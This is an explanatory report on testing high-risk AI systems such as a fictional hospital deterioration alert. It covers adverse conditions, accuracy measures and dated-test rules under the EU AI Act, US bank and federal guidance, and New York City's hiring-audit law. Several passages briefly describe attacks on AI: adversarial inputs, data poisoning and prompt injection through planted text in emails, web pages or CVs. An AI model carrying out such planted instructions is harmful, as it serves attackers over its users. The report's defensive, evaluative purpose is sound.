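# Testing high-risk AI systems under adverse conditions, and knowing when they were last tested

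## What it means to test an AI system under adverse conditions

An adverse-condition test is a planned test of how an AI system performs under attack, on changed or poor data, or when something it depends on fails. Such tests matter most for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Software that helps doctors choose whom to treat is one example, and software that controls a car's brakes is another. (In the European Union's AI Act "high-risk" is a legal category, tied to listed products and areas of use.)

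A board member, regulator or customer may ask when someone last tested a high-risk AI system under adverse conditions, and what happened. A useful answer gives the date, the version of the system, the conditions the testers created and the result they measured. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for responsible AI, includes a yes-or-no question about whether a system has been tested against attack, data drift and human error. A truthful "yes" gives none of those details and remains true for years, through any number of new versions. Clinton and Kenyon (2025), in *Boardroom Tool*, suggest that company directors ask how their use of AI affects the company's risk, and a manager will struggle to answer if nobody can find or date the last serious test.

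Suppose a hospital uses an alert that estimates every hour, for each patient on the general wards, the probability that the patient will deteriorate and need intensive care within 24 hours. The alert uses vital signs, laboratory results and age, and it messages a nurse when the estimate reaches a threshold. The software company that developed the alert and put it on the market is its provider, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is its deployer. The hospital's chief executive asks when anyone last tested the alert under adverse conditions, and the company replies that the alert is 92% accurate on held-out data. The reply may well be true, but it doesn't include the date of any test under adverse conditions.

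### Why accuracy on held-out data is not an answer

Held-out data are cases that developers set aside while they build a model. They then test the model on these cases, because it can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones. But the held-out cases come from the same population as the training cases, often from the same hospitals, years and machines. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call this kind of test internal validation and contrast it with external validation, in which researchers try the model on patients from another place, period or setting. External validation is closer to an adverse-condition test because it exposes the model to one sort of change. But neither kind of data normally includes attempts to fool the model or periods when the laboratory's computer was down.

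Accuracy can also be misleading when few patients deteriorate. If 5 of every 100 ward patients deteriorate, a program that never raised an alert would be 95% accurate, which is higher than the company's 92%, but it would be useless because it would miss all 5.

A held-out test also exercises only the model, the part of the system that turns inputs into an estimate. Nurses rely as well on the feed that carries laboratory results, the server that runs the model, and the service that delivers the message. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, point out that failures can arise from the interaction of such parts, so a test of the model alone may not support a conclusion about the whole system. The test data can also hide problems caused by late results, because researchers often assemble the file weeks afterwards, when those results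 have arrived, whereas the live alert has to work with whatever data is available when it runs.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that developers mostly run pre-release tests in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. It also says that AI outputs typically vary even when the input does not, so one good response to a test case does not guarantee another.

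### The three families of adverse condition

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists data drift, adversarial attacks and component malfunctions as the sources of trouble. Most adverse conditions a tester will want to create fall into one of these three categories.

In a deliberate attack, someone tries to make the system err, misbehave or give up information. The standard example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision software classifies it as a speed limit sign. The altered sign is an adversarial input, meaning one designed to make the system go wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes this as evasion. Attackers can also poison the data a model learns from, or query a model until its answers reveal something about its training data. Systems built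 on language models also face prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the system will process, such as a web page or an email, and the system may carry them out. On the hospital's wards, an intruder in the network might lower a patient's recorded heart rate just enough to keep the estimate below the threshold.

Data can change or be of poor quality without anyone attacking the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a clinic that buys a new X-ray machine. The patients are the same, but the images differ in format or presentation from those the model was trained on. This is data shift, a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a system and the data it now receives. When the shift, or the resulting change in performance, develops over time in use,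 it is usually called drift. Data can also be noisy, incomplete, or distorted by dirt on a sensor. And a system can alter its own data. If nurses respond to the hospital's alert and treat patients early, some of those patients never need intensive care, and the alert's correct warnings about them look like false alarms in the records.

The remaining family is the failure of a component or service. For example, a shop's card-fraud check may depend on an outside company for each customer's purchase history. When that company's service goes down, the check must approve the sale without the history, refuse it, or pass it to a person. Each option has drawbacks, and somebody should have chosen one beforehand. In the hospital, the laboratory feed might stop at 2 a.m. while the alert goes on producing estimates from the previous day's blood results, with nothing on the nurse's screen looking wrong.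 A test has to establish whether the system detects the loss, whether it warns anyone, and whether a nurse can take over in time.

The families overlap. Laboratory values may go missing because an intruder deleted them, because doctors now order fewer blood tests, or because a cable failed. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), by a committee of the US National Academies, uses the term "AI corruption" for both deliberate and unintentional causes, and includes heavy rain, fog and hardware faults among the unintentional ones. As Nolte and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act instead treats unintended errors and faults under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity.

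Distinguishing attacks from natural conditions such as fog is useful to testers because an attacker can study a defence and change tactics. A repeated fog test measures much the same thing each time, but a test that repeats last year's attacks may measure very little. The required tests can also differ. Under *Statement 28* of the Australian government's AI standard, agencies must carry out failure testing, fault injection (causing a fault on purpose) and stress testing, but only "should" carry out adversarial testing. A system could therefore meet every mandatory item there without anyone having attacked it. Owotogbe and colleagues describe robustness as condition-specific, meaning that evidence that an image classifier copes with noise does not establish that it copes with an attacker.

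### Four measures

To report what happened in a test, the testers need numbers, and four measures recur.

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the alert flags. If the hospital lowers the alert's threshold, sensitivity rises, but the alert also produces more false alarms.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

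Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the alert is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it assigns a 20% risk will deteriorate.

A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the alert estimates ten patients' risks of deterioration at 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 40, 30, 20 and 20%, and only the patients at 90% and 70% deteriorate. Pairing each of these two with each of the eight who stay well gives 16 pairs. The alert ranks 15 of them correctly; its one mistake is to place a patient who stays well, at 80%, above the deteriorating patient at 70%. AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, which is excellent. But the estimates add up to 500%, so the alert predicts five deteriorations, and only two occur. The ratio of observed to expected cases is 2/5, or 0.4, and any ratio below 1 means that the model overstates risk on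 average.

Multiplying every estimate by 0.4 keeps the patients in the same order, so AUROC does not change. The expected number falls to two, and the average error falls to zero. But the highest estimate is now 36%, so if the hospital had set its threshold at 50%, the corrected alert would flag nobody.

| | Original estimates | Estimates multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deteriorations | 5 | 2 |
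| Observed deteriorations | 2 | 2 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Patients flagged at a 50% threshold | 5 | 0 |
| Sensitivity at a 50% threshold | 100% | 0% |

Ten patients are far too few for a real test, but the arithmetic is the same for ten thousand. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which all of a cancer model's probabilities are divided by 100. Its AUROC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery. They also warn that a model can overstate risk for some patients and understate it for others, so that the errors cancel in the average. They therefore recommend a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk across the whole range. If the data change because the hospital begins to admit healthier patients, the alert may rank them as well as before but overstate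 the risk of nearly all of them, and a tester who reports only AUROC will miss the error.

The usual measure for deliberate attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. If testers try 100 times to push a deteriorating patient's estimate below the threshold and succeed 12 times, the rate is 12%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the rate depends on which attacks the testers chose, how they configured the system, and who or what judged success. With a chatbot, the judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another AI model, and any of them can be wrong.

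An attack success rate also depends on how testers count attempts. If an attack works one time in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once. For the same attack on the same system, testers could correctly report 10% per attempt or 65% over ten attempts. The rate is close to meaningless unless testers also report the attacks, the settings, the judge and the number of attempts.

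### Test, monitoring and audit

People use these three words loosely, and the looseness makes it easy to answer the chief executive's question with the wrong date.

In a test, someone creates defined conditions and checks whether the system meets a standard set beforehand. For example, one night in March the hospital's engineers might cut the laboratory feed to a copy of the alert for two hours and record what it does. Monitoring means measuring the system in use after release, sometimes continuously. The hospital might count every hour how many patients have no recent blood result. In an audit, someone judges evidence. In June, a reviewer might read the record of the March test and the monitoring logs, then decide whether they support the company's robustness claim, its statement that a named version keeps a stated level of performance under stated conditions.

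Monitoring cannot replace a test, because it covers only the conditions that happen to occur. Logs from a year without an outage don't show how the system behaves during one. A real outage does provide evidence if the hospital recorded it properly, though nobody chose its severity or timing. An audit cannot replace a test either. The June audit may rest on a test from the year before, in which case the system was last tested then, not in June. An audit's value also depends on what the auditor could examine. Owotogbe and colleagues explain that some auditors can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while others may inspect the model's internals, or the code, documents and internal test results around it.

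People also mistake safeguards for tests. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, such as a backup server or a procedure for handing over to a human, from tests, such as injecting a fault to see whether the system withstands it. A provider who replies that the alert has a backup server has described a control, and would still need a test to show whether the backup takes over when the main server fails.

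### Why a result can expire

A test result describes one version of a system, in one setting, at one time. It can stop describing the system in use for four reasons:

- The system changes. The company releases a new version, or the hospital moves the threshold, and the old result now belongs to an arrangement that no longer runs on the wards.
- Its data change. The laboratory replaces an analyser, or the hospital opens a ward for a kind of patient who was rare in the test data. The software can be identical to the last byte and still perform differently.
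- Its attackers change. Vassilev and colleagues describe the range of effective attacks as "rapidly evolving", so a system that withstood every attack its testers knew may fall to one that somebody published a month later.
- Its suppliers change. A cloud company updates the service on which the alert runs, or an outside developer replaces a model inside it, and the hospital may never hear of it. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want auditors to list such outside dependencies and to state how far limited access to them restricts any conclusion.

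## Which rules require dated tests, and how they have been followed

Most regulators do not say when a test result expires. Under the European Union's AI Act, each provider chooses its own testing frequency. US bank supervisors leave the timing to the bank, and US federal agencies write their own schedules. New York City sets a limit of one year, but its law concerns discrimination by hiring software, and an employer can comply even if no one has tested how the software handles an attack or a loss of data. Still, the city has required employers to publish dated results since 2023, and several groups have checked whether they did.

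### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks the changes in the Act's text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. No provider has yet had to obey the provisions described here, so nobody can say how well they work.

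Suppose the hospital is in the EU, its alert counts as high-risk under the Act, and the company puts the alert on the market in March 2029. Article 9 requires the company to test the alert before then, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The company could not decide that 70% was enough after its tests showed that the alert caught 71% of deteriorating patients.

Article 15 sets out much of what the tests must establish. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and withstand outsiders who try to alter its behaviour through attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. The tests under Article 9 must ensure that the system meets these requirements, so the two articles together seem to require testing under adverse conditions before release. But neither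 specifies which tests to run or how much resilience is enough. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and where none exist, the provider will have to justify its own pass mark.

Article 17(1)(d) is the important provision for the period after release. Each provider must keep a written quality management system that includes test procedures for use before, during and after development "and the frequency with which they have to be carried out". The clause sets no frequency itself, so a provider could write "every month" or "every three years". A regulator might object that a three-year gap cannot support a claim of consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, but could not cite a required interval from the Act.

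The clause could still be useful to an inspector, who couldn't call a test late without a written frequency. Once the company has written "every six months", the inspector can ask for the last four reports, and if one is missing, the company has broken its own procedure.

Whatever the schedule, Article 43 requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment, which demonstrates that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change to the system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the company adapted the ward alert for newborn babies, it would probably have to repeat the assessment. Retraining is harder to classify. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider worked out in advance and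 documented do not count as substantial modifications.

Article 43 also does not apply to events outside the system, such as the laboratory replacing its analyser or a researcher publishing a new attack, because the alert itself has not changed. The Act leaves such events to post-market monitoring under Article 72. Article 3 describes this as the provider's work of collecting and reviewing experience from use to spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, and Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that the monitoring data reveal. Good monitoring might well detect the effect of the new analyser, but probably not a weakness that no attacker has yet tried to exploit.

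The Act does set one fixed time limit. When an independent assessor, called a notified body, certifies a system, the certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed areas of use. An extension requires a reassessment, but four or five years is a long time to rely on a test of how a system withstands attacks. In the listed areas, only biometric systems can involve a notified body. Providers of the rest, including hiring and credit-scoring software, assess themselves and so have no certificate to renew.

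Annex IV of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the technical documentation to include test logs and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. Article 11 now lets small, medium-sized and some mid-sized companies supply the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. Whether a small provider's file shows a date for every test may depend on the design of that form.

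Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to the authorities until ten years after the system went on the market, regardless of when a test was done. For the hospital's alert, that period ends in March 2039, so the company could discard a test report from January 2039 after two months, even if the wards were still using the alert.

The hospital has a weaker right to information than the authorities. It receives the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect that level. The article does not list the test date among the required contents, so a hospital that wants it should ask for it in the contract.

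### US bank guidance

US banks use statistical models to score loan applicants, value portfolios and flag suspicious payments, and their supervisors have advised them on the risks since 2011. The current guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces the 2011 letter, SR 11-7.

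SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval for validation, which means checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, or for the continuing monitoring that follows. The timing and frequency of validation depend on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much the bank changes it, the limits of the data, and "other practical constraints". The frequency of monitoring reports depends on the kind of model, its importance to the bank, and whether new data or methods have become available. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier if it takes extra care, for instance by limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

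The older letter, SR 11-7, was more definite and called for a review of each model at least once a year. Supervisors had begun to move away from annual checks before they replaced the letter. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, cites a 2025 clarification that community banks need not validate their models annually.

This flexibility is defensible. A fraud model faces criminals who change their methods every week, while a model that values a stable set of mortgages may hardly change in a year, so a single interval would be too long for the first or needlessly short for the second. But the flexibility also means that nobody outside the bank can tell whether a test is overdue without reading the bank's own policy. Even a supervisor who has read the policy can enforce little under the guidance, which is mainly for banks with more than $30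 billion in assets and sets no binding standards. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider such models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's loan-scoring model but not an assistant that reads customers' emails and acts on them, even though the assistant is the one exposed to prompt injection. The agencies add in a footnote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The OCC announced in its bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative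 and agentic AI.

### US federal agencies

The US government has stricter rules for its own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, set them out on 3 April 2025 in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo applies special requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services, among other things. Agencies had 365 days to put a set of minimum practices in place and document them, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

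The memo requires an agency to test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the vendor will not share its code, model or data, the agency can query the service and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that contains a schedule for periodic reassessment, rules for reassessment after significant modifications, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. After deployment, it must conduct further testing and periodic human review "where feasible", with monitoring designed to detect changes in the system, its data or its setting.

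As in the EU, those who must follow the rule set their own testing schedule. The memo exempts small pilots that meet certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify every waiver annually, including waivers from testing, but test results have no annual expiry date.

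Agencies report on all this in public inventories of their AI uses, and the inventory form is the weak point. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency answers a multiple-choice question about whether it has conducted pre-deployment testing for each deployed high-impact use. The only date field is for the start of operation or of the pilot. A reader learns as little from a truthful "yes" as from one on Tradewind AI's checklist. Agencies also report whether the AI has an appropriate fail-safe, but the form has no field for whether anyone has tried it.

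When the deadline arrived on 3 April 2026, the news outlet FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed response. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment status, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. NASA's spokesperson said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but according to NASA's inventory, the monitoring protocols were still in development and nobody had completed an independent review.

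The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had neither posted updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security was in a partial government shutdown at the time, though a Brookings Institution analyst told FedScoop that the department had known the deadline was coming. The department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph people and identify them by face or other biometric data.

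The Environmental Protection Agency decided that an AI records-management system was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy decided the same about two uses of Microsoft's Copilot software, so the minimum practices stopped applying to them. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But they show that an agency can remove a system from the list of untested high-impact uses without testing it. FedScoop's findings are also about forms and statements, so the fact that Veterans Affairs completed its fields is only weak evidence of how its 90 systems behave when something goes wrong.

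### New York City's one-year limit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or sorts job applicants, or employees up for promotion, and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The city's implementing rules, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, clarify that an employer may not "use or continue to use" a tool if more than a year has passed since its latest audit.

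The law also requires the employer to post on its website the date of the most recent audit, a summary of the results, and the date it began using the tool, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The results summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. Employers must also notify candidates that they use a tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

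A bias audit compares how a tool treats applicants grouped by sex and by race or ethnicity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

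These audits do not test tools under adverse conditions. The auditor normally works from records of ordinary applications, and a tool with perfect ratios might still be manipulated by instructions hidden in a CV. Like this law, one that required annual adverse-condition tests would need an annual deadline, a duty to publish the date and result, and a regulator that has to notice when somebody neither tests nor publishes. It would probably run into the same difficulties.

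### Why few published audits do not prove violation

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits in the autumn of 2023. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511. Most of those listed were firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and the rest were leading providers of internships. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked everything the students had found, and emails to employers turned up two audit reports the students had missed.

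The study found that 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. The share was no higher than 5% among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Eleven employers had posted both documents.

The students found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but not all of those employers were necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses. It might use one without having heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit and be keeping it private. It might have sent its notices by email or post, which the law allows, or have put the documents somewhere the students did not look. Only some of these cases would be violations, and a searcher cannot tell them apart, so an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that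 it broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

The definition of a covered tool makes the uncertainty worse. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Two employers can run identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Each employer makes that judgement itself, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, which is a lawful way to comply.

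Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many employers used a covered tool. If 20 of the 391 did, including all 18 with reports, then 90% complied with the duty to publish. If 300 did, only 6% complied. Nobody outside the employers knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the 18 may include a few cautious firms that the law did not cover.

Some employers nevertheless appear to hide their audits. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues also found an employer that had taken down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 in two areas. Employers have a financial reason to hide poor results. The city's penalties for one continuing violation come to at most $547,500 a year, whereas a federal discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might help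 the plaintiff. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8. This is consistent with employers publishing mainly good results, though the study could not rule out other explanations.

The same thing could easily happen with adverse-condition tests. A provider whose system had failed 40% of its attack tests would have a strong incentive to decide that a publication rule did not cover it, and the public would see mostly passing results.

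### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), describe a longer search, from July 2023 to early November 2024. It took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report often covers several tools or positions. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Such software often includes automated screening but need not count as a covered tool, so the gap between 2% and 98% is ambiguous in the same way as the students' 5%.

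The researchers found that employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. This was apparently legal, since the law requires only the most recent audit. As a result, readers can see the latest date but can't tell whether the employer met the previous year's deadline or whether the results have worsened. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared from its website before they had preserved it properly.

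Using the copies to check whether audits recurred, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 are not all violations, since an employer may have stopped using the tool, and an audit from December 2023 was still valid when the search ended in November 2024. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the previous audit, which would give the employer a new audit date but no new evidence about how the tool now behaves.

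The documents also made it hard to tell what the auditors had examined. The law requires employers to disclose when they began using a tool, but the researchers could not find that date in 86% of the audits. Without version numbers or similar details, they often could not tell whether a vendor had changed its software between audits, so they could not interpret changes in the ratios. The rules also allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

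When there are too few real records, auditors may use "test data" from other sources, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. Neither result seems to provide any information about the tool in use, yet an employer could post either report with a current date.

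Missing information can also undermine a result based on real applicants. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have had. If the tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower figure assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all.

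In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women and half of the men. If there were also 25 applicants of unknown sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 0.32 (40/125) to 0.52 (65/125), depending on how many of the 25 advanced. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the impact ratio would lie between 0.64 and 1.04, so the published 0.8 is compatible with a clear disadvantage for women or with none. On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the figure fell to 28%.

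As published, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the nine ratios out of 386 in the Cornell study, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. One audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and it is included in the 53% if any of them is below 0.8. The later search also covered more employers and another year of audits.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit each audit to the regulator for a central public register, post it at a new web address that includes the year, and keep earlier audits online. With a register, overwriting an old audit would no longer remove it from public view. The register would not solve null compliance, because an employer that decided the law did not cover its tool would submit nothing.

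### How the city enforced the law

Job seekers and academics can see only what employers publish, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can investigate. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, concluded that the department had not designed or put in place an effective system of enforcement. The audit, Report 2024-N-6, covered July 2023 to June 2025 (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026).

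The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 information line and tried to complain about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants who do not know that a tool has scored them also cannot complain about its audit.

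The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Its writers, Timko and Schmidt, work for DCI Consulting, which has an interest in how strictly the city reviews the audits because it conducts Local Law 144 audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

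These 17 are potential violations, and they can't be used to estimate a rate for employers in general because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Reviewing them could uncover bad audits but not employers that had published none. The comparison is still informative about the regulator, because two teams read the same documents and one found 17 times as many problems as the other. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller attributed the difference to the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

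Timko and Schmidt report that the department did not routinely monitor whether employers met New York's annual audit requirement, and did not identify the dates of their audits. Wright and colleagues had attributed the department's reliance on complaints to the law, which they read as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff disagreed. They found that the law allows proactive enforcement, but that the department rarely undertook it.

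In its response, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and it promised to monitor the annual audits from then on. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

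Connecticut has since borrowed from New York's law but left out the annual audit. Cunningham and Witt explain that the state's new AI law, Senate Bill 5, will require employers from 1 October 2027 to tell applicants and employees about the tools they use and the data those tools analyse. The law does not require employers to test for bias, but a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider any testing the employer has done.

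## Setting the claim, the test conditions and the pass mark

If a company says only that its system is robust, no test result can contradict it. A testable claim has to specify what the system must withstand and how well it must still work. The EU and US rules mostly leave those choices to the provider, the bank or the agency. They should choose before seeing any results, as the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a condition that the system happened to survive.

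### The hospital's alert, version 3.2

The fictional hospital now runs version 3.2 of its alert for patients likely to deteriorate within 24 hours. The new version also uses a language model to read referral letters from family doctors. The language model picks out long-term illnesses and current medicines and passes them to the risk model, which estimates the patient's risk of deteriorating.

The company that provides the alert did not develop the language model. It pays another developer for access over the internet.

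The company claims that version 3.2 has a sensitivity of at least 80% when a fifth of laboratory values are missing, which means it should still find at least 80 of every 100 deteriorations. This claim is much better than calling the system "robust", but the company could still meet it in ways the hospital would not accept.

### A claim that can fail

Owotogbe and colleagues want a robustness claim to include the criteria for acceptance. For the hospital's alert, the full claim might look like this:

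| Part of the claim | The hospital's wording | What vaguer wording would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Alert 3.2, with the release and settings of its language model and the current threshold | A test of 3.1, or of 3.2 with a lower threshold |
| System boundary | Everything from the arrival of results and letters to the nurse's message | A test of the risk model alone |
| Population | Adults on all general wards | A test that omits the wards where the alert does badly |
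| Condition and severity | A fifth of laboratory values missing | A test with one value in a hundred missing |
| Measure | Share of deteriorations with at least one message in the preceding 24 hours | A report of AUROC instead |
| Pass mark | 80%, with a rule for handling uncertainty | A decision after the results are in |

Even under this wording, a message sent five minutes before a patient collapses would count as a success, so the hospital may want to set a minimum warning time. The testers must also say which fifth of the values they removed, since scattered missing values may do less damage than losing every result for a fifth of the patients.

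A version number may not identify everything the testers ran. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) scored 28 language models on questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have separate scores. Epstein reached three other models through a different service, without setting the temperature (which controls how much a model's answers vary), and treats their scores as a separate group. The hospital should record the language model's release and settings, because these could change while the alert's version number stays at 3.2.

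The claim should state the threshold, because a company can reach almost any sensitivity by lowering it. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) simulates a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19. At a threshold of 30%, the model flagged 86.7% of the patients who deteriorated and left 50.8% of the others unflagged. At 10%, it flagged 98.8% of those who deteriorated but left only 14.7% of the others unflagged. A hospital that sets a pass mark for sensitivity should therefore also set a limit on false alarms.

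The severity of the test condition and the mix of patients can matter just as much. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a small language model that makes diagnoses. The system accepts the half of the diagnoses that seem to have the most complete evidence and sends the rest to doctors. Among 181 liver cancer patients with complete records, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. The figure was 94.5% when the researchers removed the radiologists' written conclusions, and 84.6% when they removed all the imaging. Either test could be described as "missing imaging information". In a group of 514 patients with complete records but more cases of a less common liver cancer, 88.3% of the accepted diagnoses were correct.

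### The evidence behind the checklist

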